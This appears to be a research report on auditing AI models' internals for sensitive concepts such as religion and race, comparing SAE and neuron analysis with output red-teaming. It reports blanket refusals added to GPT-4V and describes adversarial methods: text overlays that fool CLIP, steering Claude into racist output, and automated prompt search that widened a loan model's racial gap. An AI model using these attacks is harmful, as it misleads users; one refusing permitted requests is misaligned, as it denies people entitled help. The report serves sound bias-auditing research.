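# Finding socially sensitive concepts inside AI models before release

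## What it means to look for a sensitive concept inside a model

A representation audit searches the inside of a trained AI model for concepts and associations that could cause harm once people use the model. The models are neural networks, either language models, which take in and produce text, or image-text models, which relate pictures to words. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until it does its task well. In the process, the network can learn concepts such as religion or body weight from the data without anyone writing rules about them. Researchers can search for these concepts, as a group at OpenAI did in 2021 with an image-text model named CLIP.

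Companies also test models from the outside. In output red-teaming, testers give a model inputs meant to draw out harmful behaviour and judge its outputs. This is black-box work because it needs access only to inputs and outputs, whereas a representation audit is white-box work because the auditor has to read the model's internals. Researchers disagree about whether reading the internals predicts later harm any better than testing outputs, partly because "the model contains this concept" can mean several different things.

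In this report, a sensitive concept is one tied to a protected or stigmatised trait, or to sexual or hateful content. Race, religion and gender are the usual examples. Others include age, disability, gender identity, physical appearance, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, all of which *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) covers. Finding a sensitive concept in a model does not by itself mean the model has a fault, since a model needs a representation of Islam, for example, to answer a question about Ramadan.

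### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, which the model's layers then revise one after another. These numbers are called activations. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and anyone with access to the network can record a neuron's activation for any input.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has more concepts to represent than dimensions to put them in. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that switching off individual stereotype neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 barely changed how stereotyped the models' text was.

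Researchers also look for directions. A list of a few thousand activations is a point in a space with as many dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space rather than to a single axis. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to run the model on two contrasting groups of inputs, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. If one group contains sentences about Islam and the other contains matching sentences about Christianity, the difference is a candidate direction for that contrast. Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a person's religion, from activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not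 use it.

Both methods find only what the researcher thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relaxes that. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary, and each item of the dictionary is a feature. Anthropic's researchers, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describe the two layers of the SAE they trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet: an encoder turns the activations into a longer list of feature values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

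‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where x is the original activation, x̂ the reconstruction, z the list of feature values, and ‖z‖₀ the number of features that are not zero. The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting the price. Nobody tells the SAE which features to find, as Google DeepMind (2024) stresses, and so somebody has to work out afterwards what each one means.

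One real example is feature 14918 in an SAE for layer 16 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE's dictionary has 16,384 features. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, feature 14918 is active on 0.297% of tokens in a large sample of text. When it is active, it pushes the model towards words like "mosques", "Mohammed" and "Islam". Its label is "references to Islamic culture, history, or terminology".

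That label came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and ask a model what they have in common. Google PAIR, a Google research group, calls this model an "autolabeler". For a feature four layers earlier in the same network, the label on Neuronpedia combines Islamic and Arab themes. Gemma-2-2B has no single "Islam feature"; the one an auditor finds depends on the layer and the dictionary.

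### Testing what a feature does

A feature's label depends on the texts used to write it, so it can be wrong for other kinds of text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, ran hospital discharge notes through Gemma-2 models and found that a feature labelled as vehicle maintenance and repairs fired on heart-valve replacements. To find a feature for race, they trained a probe on the feature values of notes from Black and white patients and took the feature with the largest weight. It fired on "African American", but also on cocaine use and incarceration. An auditor who relied on the general-purpose label would have missed the link to cocaine use and incarceration.

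A label describes what switches a feature on but not how the feature affects the output, which researchers test by steering and ablation. Steering means raising a feature or direction while the model runs. Ahsan and Wallace added to the race feature a multiple of the largest feature value in the same input, decoded the result back into activations, and let the model continue. In one example, Gemma-2-2B was given a clinical note and answered that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk of becoming belligerent. After steering, it answered that the patient was African American and at risk. Ablation means removing the feature or direction. When the model wrote 500 short case histories of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. With the race feature set to zero, the share fell to 46%.

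Steering results can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, object that researchers usually test one feature at one strength and treat its label as confirmed. They steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labeled as the stock disclaimer "as an AI". At a moderately high strength, the model stopped giving the disclaimer instead of giving it more often, and in a minority of samples it wrote coherently in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. They also found that pushing activations in a random direction by a comparable amount reduced the variety of words in the text by about a third. Bad behavior under steering may therefore only reflect damage to the model, and researchers can't tell whether it does without comparing against random directions.

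### Four claims that people run together

Suppose a researcher reports having found Islam and terrorism inside a model. The report could amount to any of these:

1. The model represents the concept.
2. The model links the concept to something else, such as a religion to terrorism.
3. The link changes the model's outputs.
4. The changed outputs harm someone.

Research on bias makes a related distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic measures, neither of which measures injury to a person. Intrinsic measures are computed from a model's representations, so they give evidence about the link. Extrinsic measures are computed from the model's results on a task, so they give evidence about the outputs.

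A model can represent a religion without linking it especially to terrorism, as Gemma-2-2B does with Buddhism. Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, fed short sentences such as "This is the Quran" to several models and recorded which features activated most strongly. Gemma-2-2B's representations of the five religions tested were about equally coherent. Islam shared 45 features with prompts about terrorism, while each of the others shared 36 or 37. On a scale where the average religion scores 100, Islam scores 117 and the others score 94 to 96.

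The measure is blunt, though. The whole gap is eight or nine features, and because the scale is relative, five religions with equally strong links to terrorism would all score 100. A single feature can also contain a link. Neuronpedia lists a GPT-2 feature labeled "references to Islamist groups and terrorism", which promotes "jihadist", "extremist" and also "mosqu", the start of "mosque". A model needs to represent Islamist terrorism, but the promotion of "mosqu" is worrying. Simbeck and Mahran did not test whether any of these links affected the models' outputs.

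A sensitive concept represented inside a model may not affect its decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. It approved 27.13% of the Black-named applications and 27.27% of the white-named ones. Inside the model, the average gap between the two sets of activations grew through almost all the layers, then collapsed at the last one. When the researchers added that gap back in the middle layers, at up to forty times its natural size, nearly all of the 32 white-named approvals they tested became denials. Gaps computed between names of the same race had much less effect. The gap was therefore linked to denial in some sense, but the link did not change decisions on ordinary applications. It is unclear how much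 weight to give an effect that requires such a large intervention.

Outputs can also change without causing much harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) compared answers to the same request from users with different names. When asked for a story, ChatGPT gave users with female-sounding names a female protagonist more often, which some users would like and others would not. A language model judged that under 1% of the differences due to names reflected a harmful stereotype, or around 0.1% of all cases. Its ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time on gender and less often on race. The study bears only on whether changed outputs are harmful, because OpenAI did not look inside ChatGPT, and "harmful" here means that a rater judged the text to be so.

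### How output red-teaming works

Testers begin by choosing scenarios, and their choice can greatly affect the results. Karvonen and Marks gave models résumés that were identical except for signs of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. In simple set-ups, the models treated the candidates alike. The researchers then added details a real employer might supply, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

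Those résumés are an example of paired inputs, a method researchers borrowed from studies of discrimination by human employers. Everything stays fixed except the trait, so any consistent difference in the outputs must come from the trait or from whatever signals it. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to think of the trait and a way to signal it.

Expert testers cover some of what a fixed list leaves out. Before OpenAI released the image-reading version of GPT-4, it brought in outside experts to probe areas including medical advice, hateful content and stereotyping. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that an early version, given a picture of a woman and asked to advise her, focused on body weight and body positivity, which the request had not mentioned. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests about people, which it described as a conservative step,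 and built automatic tests to measure how reliably the model refused.

Other models can do the probing too. Tripathy and Buckmann had one model repeatedly rewrite the instructions to their mortgage underwriter, keeping whatever widened the racial gap. The instructions that widened it most never mentioned race, yet under them the underwriter approved 37.6% of white-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. The same underwriter had looked even-handed earlier, so a finding that outputs do not change applies only to the inputs somebody tried.

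The last step is scoring. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test in which a user gives a name more common among men or women (such as Brian or Ashley) and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o rates the differences between the responses for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI picked the test's 600-plus prompts to be about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten to get a rough estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

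OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests on eating disorders and body image for users under 18, warns against reading scores on hard cases as rates in everyday use. A low score can also be a false alarm. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, compared with 0.943 for an earlier model, but OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

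### What "predicts better" would have to mean

A fair comparison would run both methods on the same model and have each team write down its findings before release. After release, someone would have to record the harms that occurred. The methods could then be compared on harms caught, false alarms, time gained and cost.

"Harms caught" is the share of later harms that an audit named in advance, specifying the group, the task and the direction of the effect. "This model associates Black patients with incarceration" is too vague to be right or wrong about hiring. If anything, it suggests that the model would rate Black applicants lower, but Karvonen and Marks found that every model they tested favored Black applicants, including a larger model from the same Gemma-2 family. An audit can also fail to find the concept at all. Tripathy and Buckmann searched SAE features at four layers of their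 mortgage model and found none for race.

False alarms are warnings that no harm follows. An audit is prone to them because it has so many places to look. A dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs, and some will look suspicious by chance. With both methods, a correct warning can also look mistaken, because a company that heeds it may prevent the harm. OpenAI changed GPT-4V's behaviour after the body-weight finding. Nobody can tell from the released model alone what the early version would have done to its users, so a proper comparison has to keep and test the unrepaired version too.

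Time gained is how much sooner an internal audit finds a problem than output testing would have. GPT-4V finished training in 2022 and its system card is dated 25 September 2023, so nearly nine months or more passed between the two. An audit of the model's internals could have started as soon as training ended, but so could a red team. An early internal finding therefore counts as time gained only if output testing would have found the same problem later, or not before release.

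Testing a model takes computing, expert hours and access. Anyone who can use a model can send it paired résumés, which is how Karvonen and Marks tested commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Reading a model's activations requires its weights, which are the numbers set during training. The developers of those commercial systems do not publish the weights, so an outside auditor needs their permission to look inside.

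## Sensitive concepts in CLIP's neurons

OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021. Two months later, the company's own researchers described the model's neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). Many responded to harmless concepts such as dogs, weather, the colour yellow and Spider-Man. But some responded to religions, ethnic groups, pregnancy or mental illness, and a few linked a group of people to terrorism or illegal immigration. The study examined the model in general, so the researchers mostly found the sensitive neurons without searching for them specifically.

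### What CLIP computes

CLIP has two halves. The image half turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text half does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained the halves together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture ends up close to its own caption and far from other captions. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the closeness of an image I and a text t as

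sim(I, t) = ⟨M_image(I), M_text(t)⟩ / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

where M_image and M_text are the two halves. This is cosine similarity. It depends only on the angle between the two lists of numbers, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To sort pictures into categories, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and takes the caption with the highest similarity. The categories can be anything that fits in a caption, including kinds of people.

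Matching images to captions takes cultural knowledge. A picture of a politician at a microphone is hard to caption without knowing who the politician is, and Goh and colleagues suggest that this is why so much of CLIP's capacity is used for public figures. The captions also contained their writers' prejudices, and the training objective did not penalise CLIP for learning them.

The researchers examined the last convolutional layer, close to the output, in the image half of four versions of CLIP. They worked mainly on RN50x4, a mid-sized version with about 2,560 neurons in that layer.

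### Reading a neuron

The quickest way to guess what a neuron responds to is to run many images through the model and see which activate it most. If they show spiders, the word "spider" and a man in a Spider-Man costume, the neuron gets the label "Spider-Man".

A collection may lack the image that would activate a neuron most, so the researchers also made images to order. They adjusted an image's pixels step by step to push one neuron's activation as high as possible. This often produces a muddle when a neuron responds both to a person's face and to the person's written name, because the process tries to draw both at once. To avoid that, they steered it towards a theme, such as faces, text or logos. They trained a probe to tell images of the theme from other images, and then searched for the image x that maximised

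f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) is the list of activations at an earlier layer, f computes the neuron's activation from that list, w holds the probe's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards a high activation. The second rewards producing it through earlier activations that the probe associates with the theme, and the gradient ∇f limits this to the parts of the earlier layer that affect this neuron.

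Because CLIP had also learned to read text in images, the researchers could render English words as black text on a white background, feed these pictures to the image half, and record which words activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons in RN50x4 (2.5%), the top five words were all geographic. Allowing for neurons that respond to related words, such as "hockey" for Canada, they estimated that about 4% of neurons were region neurons, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

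For a few neurons, the researchers used a slower method. They divided the range from a neuron's lowest activation to its highest into equal steps and drew the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without knowing how strongly each one had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, labelled more than 1,500 images this way, including about 650 for a Donald Trump neuron. Activations are on an arbitrary scale, so the researchers measured them in standard deviations from zero. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

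### Why weak activations matter

The images that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading about what usually activates it. One of CLIP's three Africa neurons responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Among more than 400 labelled images, the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The images that activated it moderately seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. Anyone who looked only at the top images would have called this a neuron for African countries and missed its response to people of African descent.

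Medium activations are also much more common than strong ones, so ethnicity probably accounts for most of this neuron's activity in ordinary use. Goh and colleagues' tentative explanation is that a flag is rare but strong evidence of where a picture comes from, while any picture of a person contains weak evidence.

The researchers were surprised to find that some of the Trump neuron's most negative activations came from images related to black and gay rights. There were only four such images, so they tested more by searching Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and taking the top ten results for each without checking the activations first. These images reliably pushed the neuron about three to six standard deviations below zero. It is unclear how much this matters for CLIP's behaviour, because the network replaces negative activations with zero before passing them on. The next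 layer therefore receives the same value from this neuron for every image that leaves it at or below zero.

The researchers point out that their labelling estimates what share of the images at a given activation belong to a category, but not what share of the category's images activate the neuron. If a rare kind of image usually leaves the neuron near zero, it will be lost among the huge number of unrelated images there. For the Trump neuron, they partly addressed this by collecting photos of named people giving speeches and measuring the neuron's response to each person.

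### The sensitive neurons

Goh and colleagues report finding neurons closely related to age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parenthood. The table gives some examples.

| Researchers' label | What activates the neuron |
| --- | --- |
| Religions (several neurons) | A religion's symbols, iconography, buildings and texts |
| Regions (many neurons) | Place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife, and faces of the region's most common ethnic group |
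| Mental illness | Words like "depression", "therapy" and "psycho"; more weakly, drugs and sad or stressed faces |
| LGBT | Pride flags, rainbows and the word "LGBT" |
| Parental status | Children, toys, children's drawings, and words like "mom" and "dad" |
| Toxic | Hate speech and sexual content |
| Pornography | Pornographic content; the neuron also helps to represent arousal |
| Terrorism/Islam | Words like "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim" |
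| Immigration | Latin America |

Most of these are of some use in captioning pictures from the internet. The researchers note that even the toxic neuron might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. They also stress that the LGBT neuron responds to symbols and words, and that they saw no evidence of CLIP inferring anyone's sexual orientation from a face.

Race is harder to locate because CLIP represents ethnicity mainly through its region neurons. Only about 4% of these neurons represent Africa, though it has around 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. Still, the researchers found three Africa neurons, more than they had expected from a model trained on English captions.

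The last two rows of the table are more worrying, since those neurons link a group of people to something its members do not share. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the announcement that accompanied the study, describes another neuron that fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The company compared it to earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models, which it considers unacceptable. The announcement also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, which is probably the one the study calls a terrorism/Islam neuron. If so, OpenAI's own staff did not settle on whether the neuron stood for a region, a religion or a crime, and the choice of label affects which part of its behaviour looks like bias.

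### What "confident" drew on

The researchers also traced how CLIP connects pictures to words for feelings. It has a few dozen emotion neurons, far fewer than English has words for emotions, and yet it can recognise many of the less common ones. To find out how, they started from the text half. If one simplifies the step that pools information from different parts of a picture, CLIP's score for a picture and a caption is

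x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img is the list of neuron activations, x_text is the list for the caption, and W is a fixed table of numbers that training has set. For any one caption, W x_text is then a list of weights, one for each image neuron. A positive weight means that the picture matches the caption better when the neuron is active.

The researchers computed these weights for sentences such as "i am feeling jealous", using a standard list of emotion words. They then used a statistical method called sparse logistic regression to find the few neurons that best distinguished each feeling from the others, and removed by hand the ones that responded only to fragments of text. The remaining neurons represented "jealous" as success plus grumpiness, and "bored" as relaxation plus grumpiness.

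CLIP also represented some emotions using neurons for socially sensitive concepts. The LGBT neuron contributed to "accepted", a neuron for Asian culture to "pressured", and a neuron for overweight people to "confident". Goh and colleagues took these three as a sign that CLIP uses spurious correlations to caption emotions. The mental illness neuron contributed to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad", and a neuron for incarceration contributed to "persecuted".

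This goes further than finding a neuron that responds to body weight, because the weights describe how the neuron affects the match between picture and caption. To check the simplified formula, the researchers took the top neuron for each feeling, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and found that the score for the emotion word went up. But the overweight neuron may not have been the top neuron for "confident", so the check may not have covered that link. They also didn't measure how much these neurons change CLIP's scores for real photographs of people.

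Still, this is a good example of what an audit can offer. A tester checking CLIP for bias about body weight would probably have tried words like "lazy" or "unhealthy", but probably not "confident", which does not fit the usual stereotype. The association may come from captions about body positivity, but this is a guess.

### Checking the link between terrorism and Islam

A neuron may respond to two concepts by accident. CLIP has one neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another for actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined", and suspect that the concepts overlap in some superficial way, such as similar spelling. "Islam" and "terrorism" might also have shared a neuron for a superficial reason, so the researchers used pictures of printed words to check whether the whole layer linked the two.

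For each word, the researchers recorded the activations of every neuron in the layer and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 English words. They then compared the results using cosine similarity. The similarity between "Terrorist" and "Muslims" was 0.52, the highest they saw between "Terrorist" and any word that does not contain "terror".

Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, which sounds far more damning but means much less. Every picture in the test is black text on a white background, and every word's activations contain a large part that only reflects this. Call that shared part m, and call what is particular to each word d₁ or d₂. If d₁ and d₂ have the same length ‖d‖ and are at right angles to m, the similarity before subtraction is

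(‖m‖² + d₁·d₂) / (‖m‖² + ‖d‖²)

Suppose, for illustration, that m is five times as long as d₁ and d₂. Two words whose particular parts have a similarity of 0.5 then score (25 + 0.5) / (25 + 1), or 0.98, while two unrelated words score 25/26, or 0.96. Before m is subtracted, nearly all pairs of words look similar, and a strong link scores only 0.02 higher than no link.

The score of 0.52 is fairly good evidence that the link is not a quirk of one neuron. If words for other religious groups, such as "Christians", were among those tested, they must have scored lower. The test covered only printed words, so it does not show whether a photograph of a mosque, or of a woman in a headscarf, produces activations close to those for "Terrorist".

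### From neurons to wrong answers

In one part of the study, examining neurons did lead the researchers to failures in CLIP's outputs, though these didn't involve sensitive concepts. The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$", "price" and "cheap", so the researchers reasoned that writing dollar signs over a photo of almost anything might make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. They tried this on 1,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and counted a success whenever CLIP's top category changed to piggy bank.

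The dollar signs worked on 36.4% of photos. Writing "trash", which activates a neuron for waste containers, worked on 95.4%, and "meow" made CLIP classify 46.5% as Siamese cats. In each case the text changed less than 9% of the pixels.

They also looked for attacks without using the neurons, by trying the short names of ImageNet categories. This found "shark", which worked on 62.2% of photos, and other words including "pizza" and "iPod". Anyone with access to CLIP's outputs could have done the same. The one clear advantage of using the neurons was finding words that are not category names, such as "meow".

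Goh and colleagues ran no such test on the sensitive neurons. For instance, they did not measure whether CLIP matches pictures of Muslims to captions about terrorism more often than pictures of other people. They saw a neuron for a sensitive topic as a warning sign for a wide range of possible biases, though it does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. They thought such neurons might be most useful for finding biases that few people are looking for, such as a model treating parents differently because a child's drawing is visible in the background.

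OpenAI hoped that tools like these would help people find problems "ahead of time", but it released the weights of the model in question, RN50x4, along with the study. It said it was still deciding whether and how to release larger versions.

### How much an audit of neurons can miss

The researchers examined a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated but recognisable things. The remaining 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable neurons in the layer could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. That range accounts for sampling error, but not for the chance that other people would have judged the same neurons differently.

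A model can also represent a concept without having a neuron for it. OpenAI's staff ran their own photos through CLIP and noticed that it could often identify pictures taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood. They tried hard to find a San Francisco neuron but never did. They believe the information is somewhere in the activations, as a direction or in some more complicated form. The same could be true of a sensitive concept, so an auditor who finds no neuron for a group cannot conclude that CLIP does not represent the group.

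Which neurons form depends partly on chance. All four versions of CLIP have an Australia neuron, but only some have one for the UK. Donald Trump is the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every version. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the search for each new version of a model.

Output tests can also miss sensitive concepts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* reports that each neuron it covers has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A tester who runs CLIP on a hundred random images can therefore expect a given neuron to significantly affect fewer than two of them.

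### Does a neuron have one main meaning?

The labels in the CLIP study are most useful if each neuron has one main meaning. After 2021, many researchers came to doubt that neurons work this way. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023 that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The standard example of a neuron with unrelated meanings, from the early image-recognition model Inception v1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. These doubts are a large part of why the field turned to SAEs.

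In October 2026 Cammarata, who by then worked at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated jobs are mostly offshoots of the main one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

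Goh and colleagues (2021) concluded that the cat-and-car neuron responds to two separate things, because the images they synthesised for it showed a whole cat's head as well as the metal and corners of a car. Their co-author Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news site Newsroom America (2026). Experts can change their minds about even the most famous neuron in the field, so the label on an obscure one deserves some suspicion.

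The percentages have changed even more. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools were different, but so was the definition of one job, and Cammarata says the 90% depends on that definition. Counting weak activations, for example, brings in more related things. Among the sceptics cited by Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a top model that anyone understands at below 0.01%.

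Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron can have one main job and still be biased. A neuron that responds mainly to Islam and weakly to terrorism would fit the description "one main job, often with small related offshoots". Someone trying to understand the network as a whole can treat that offshoot as a detail, but it is what an auditor of sensitive concepts wants to find.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak activations matter. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in another language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that far outweighed the rest, although some were polysemantic. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Given the description,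 another model could distinguish passages that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

These results make the medium-strength findings in CLIP look less important. Weak activations are useful for discovering associations, but they may have little effect on the output. The findings could still matter, because the 2.9% is an average over all kinds of text, and a bias that affects only passages about one religion would barely change it. CLIP is also a different kind of model, so functions may not be divided among its neurons in the same way.

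Others reached similar conclusions about neurons before Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons describe its computations about as sparsely as SAE features do. This would save auditors from training an SAE first, though they may still have to read an enormous number of neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The study, which appeared in late November, did not check anyone's labels, and a test of the 90% estimate was still to come.

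### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Most labels in the CLIP study describe what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute to a language model's output. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

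One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one simple effect on the output, although its inputs mix hacking with the Bible. The automatic description of when it activates does not mention "John", so an auditor who searched the descriptions would not have learned what the neuron does.

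The terrorism/Islam neuron responds to words about both subjects, but how serious a problem it is depends on how it affects the model's output. It is a serious problem if it makes pictures of mosques match captions about terrorism, and a different, perhaps smaller one if it adds something vaguer that captions on both subjects share, such as "the Middle East in the news". The 2021 study included a way to check this, using the weights that run from captions to neurons, but applied it mainly to emotions.

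Bu and Gandelsman's work suggests that a neuron often adds more than one thing to the output in the larger versions of CLIP they studied, depending on the attention head. They examined the same final layer as Goh and colleagues, where each neuron's contribution passes through several of these heads in parallel. When they replaced each neuron's contribution with a single fixed direction that could only grow or shrink, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they did the same for each combination of a neuron and a head, accuracy did not fall. For example, a butterfly neuron combined with one head responded most to clothing with butterflies on it.

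A terrorism/Islam neuron could likewise contribute mainly "terrorism" through one head and mainly "Islam" through another, and its single label would then overstate the link between the two. Separating the heads still leaves some ambiguity, since Bu and Gandelsman found that many neuron-head combinations respond to unrelated things.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic worry about labels of any kind in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Several popular methods, including probes and SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photos of people, and got results that seemed to show it responding to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. Goh and colleagues did compare CLIP's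 neurons with random directions in the same layer and found the neurons easier to interpret, but they describe this only as their qualitative experience.

Imperfect labels can still be useful for finding harmful content. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open language models to detect harmful text, choosing each neuron by what activates it and what it adds. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

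## Sensitive concepts in language models and newer image-text models

Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's neurons one at a time. Three years later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) searched Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot, for similar concepts, using SAE features instead of neurons. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Until then, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that the public used. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024, more than two months before the study appeared.

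Because 34 million labels are too many to read, the researchers gave Claude a text on the subject they cared about and looked at which features were most active. Many of these features reflected punctuation or particular words. To filter these out, the researchers often used several texts on the subject and some on other subjects, then kept only the features that were active on every text about the subject and on none of the others.

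They found many features related to racism, sexism and slurs. Their published list includes ethnic slurs, slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity, racist claims about crime, attitudes to working mothers, and unrealistic beauty standards. One feature is labelled "References to Muslims and Islam being associated with terrorism and extremism". It resembles CLIP's terrorism/Islam neuron, but the label would also fit a feature for text that criticises the association. A model needs a feature like that to recognise prejudice.

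### What happened when Anthropic turned the features up

The researchers kept the most offensive examples out of the main text and focused on a feature they called "gender bias awareness". It is active on passages about professions dominated by one sex, such as a remark that female nurses outnumber male ones ten to one. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, Claude normally offered five versions, three with "she" and two with "he". When the researchers fixed the feature at five times its highest value in their data, Claude answered that the sentence typically takes a feminine pronoun, and added that this was an example of how gender stereotypes influence speech. Because the feature produced both the stereotype and a comment on it, it is hard to say whether an auditor should count it as a fault.

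A feature for hatred and slurs had a more dramatic effect. When Templeton and colleagues set it to twenty times its highest observed value, Claude alternated between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it. They found this unnerving, but they stress that Claude would not necessarily write such things in normal operation, since they were forcing it to do something it had been trained to resist. They usually had to push features beyond their observed range to get interesting results, and the model typically produced nonsense at around a hundred times the maximum.

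Templeton and colleagues also warned readers not to infer much from the existence of a feature, citing the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". The same applies to slurs, which will appear in the training data of any model trained on a wide range of internet text. They did not think that finding such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought it more useful to ask when the features activate, and left most of that to later work.

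For seven concepts, the researchers compared their SAE features with directions found by the subtraction method, which needs fewer resources and here used only one or two examples of each kind. In five cases, only the SAE feature steered Claude usefully. Gender bias was one of the two exceptions, where the subtraction direction worked about as well. It was also the only sensitive concept among the seven, so the comparison gives little evidence that an auditor who already knows what to look for needs an SAE. The researchers expected features to be most valuable for finding things nobody had thought to specify.

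### What a chatbot represents about its user

The features in Claude mostly concern what a text is about, but a chatbot's activations can also carry information about the person typing. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta.

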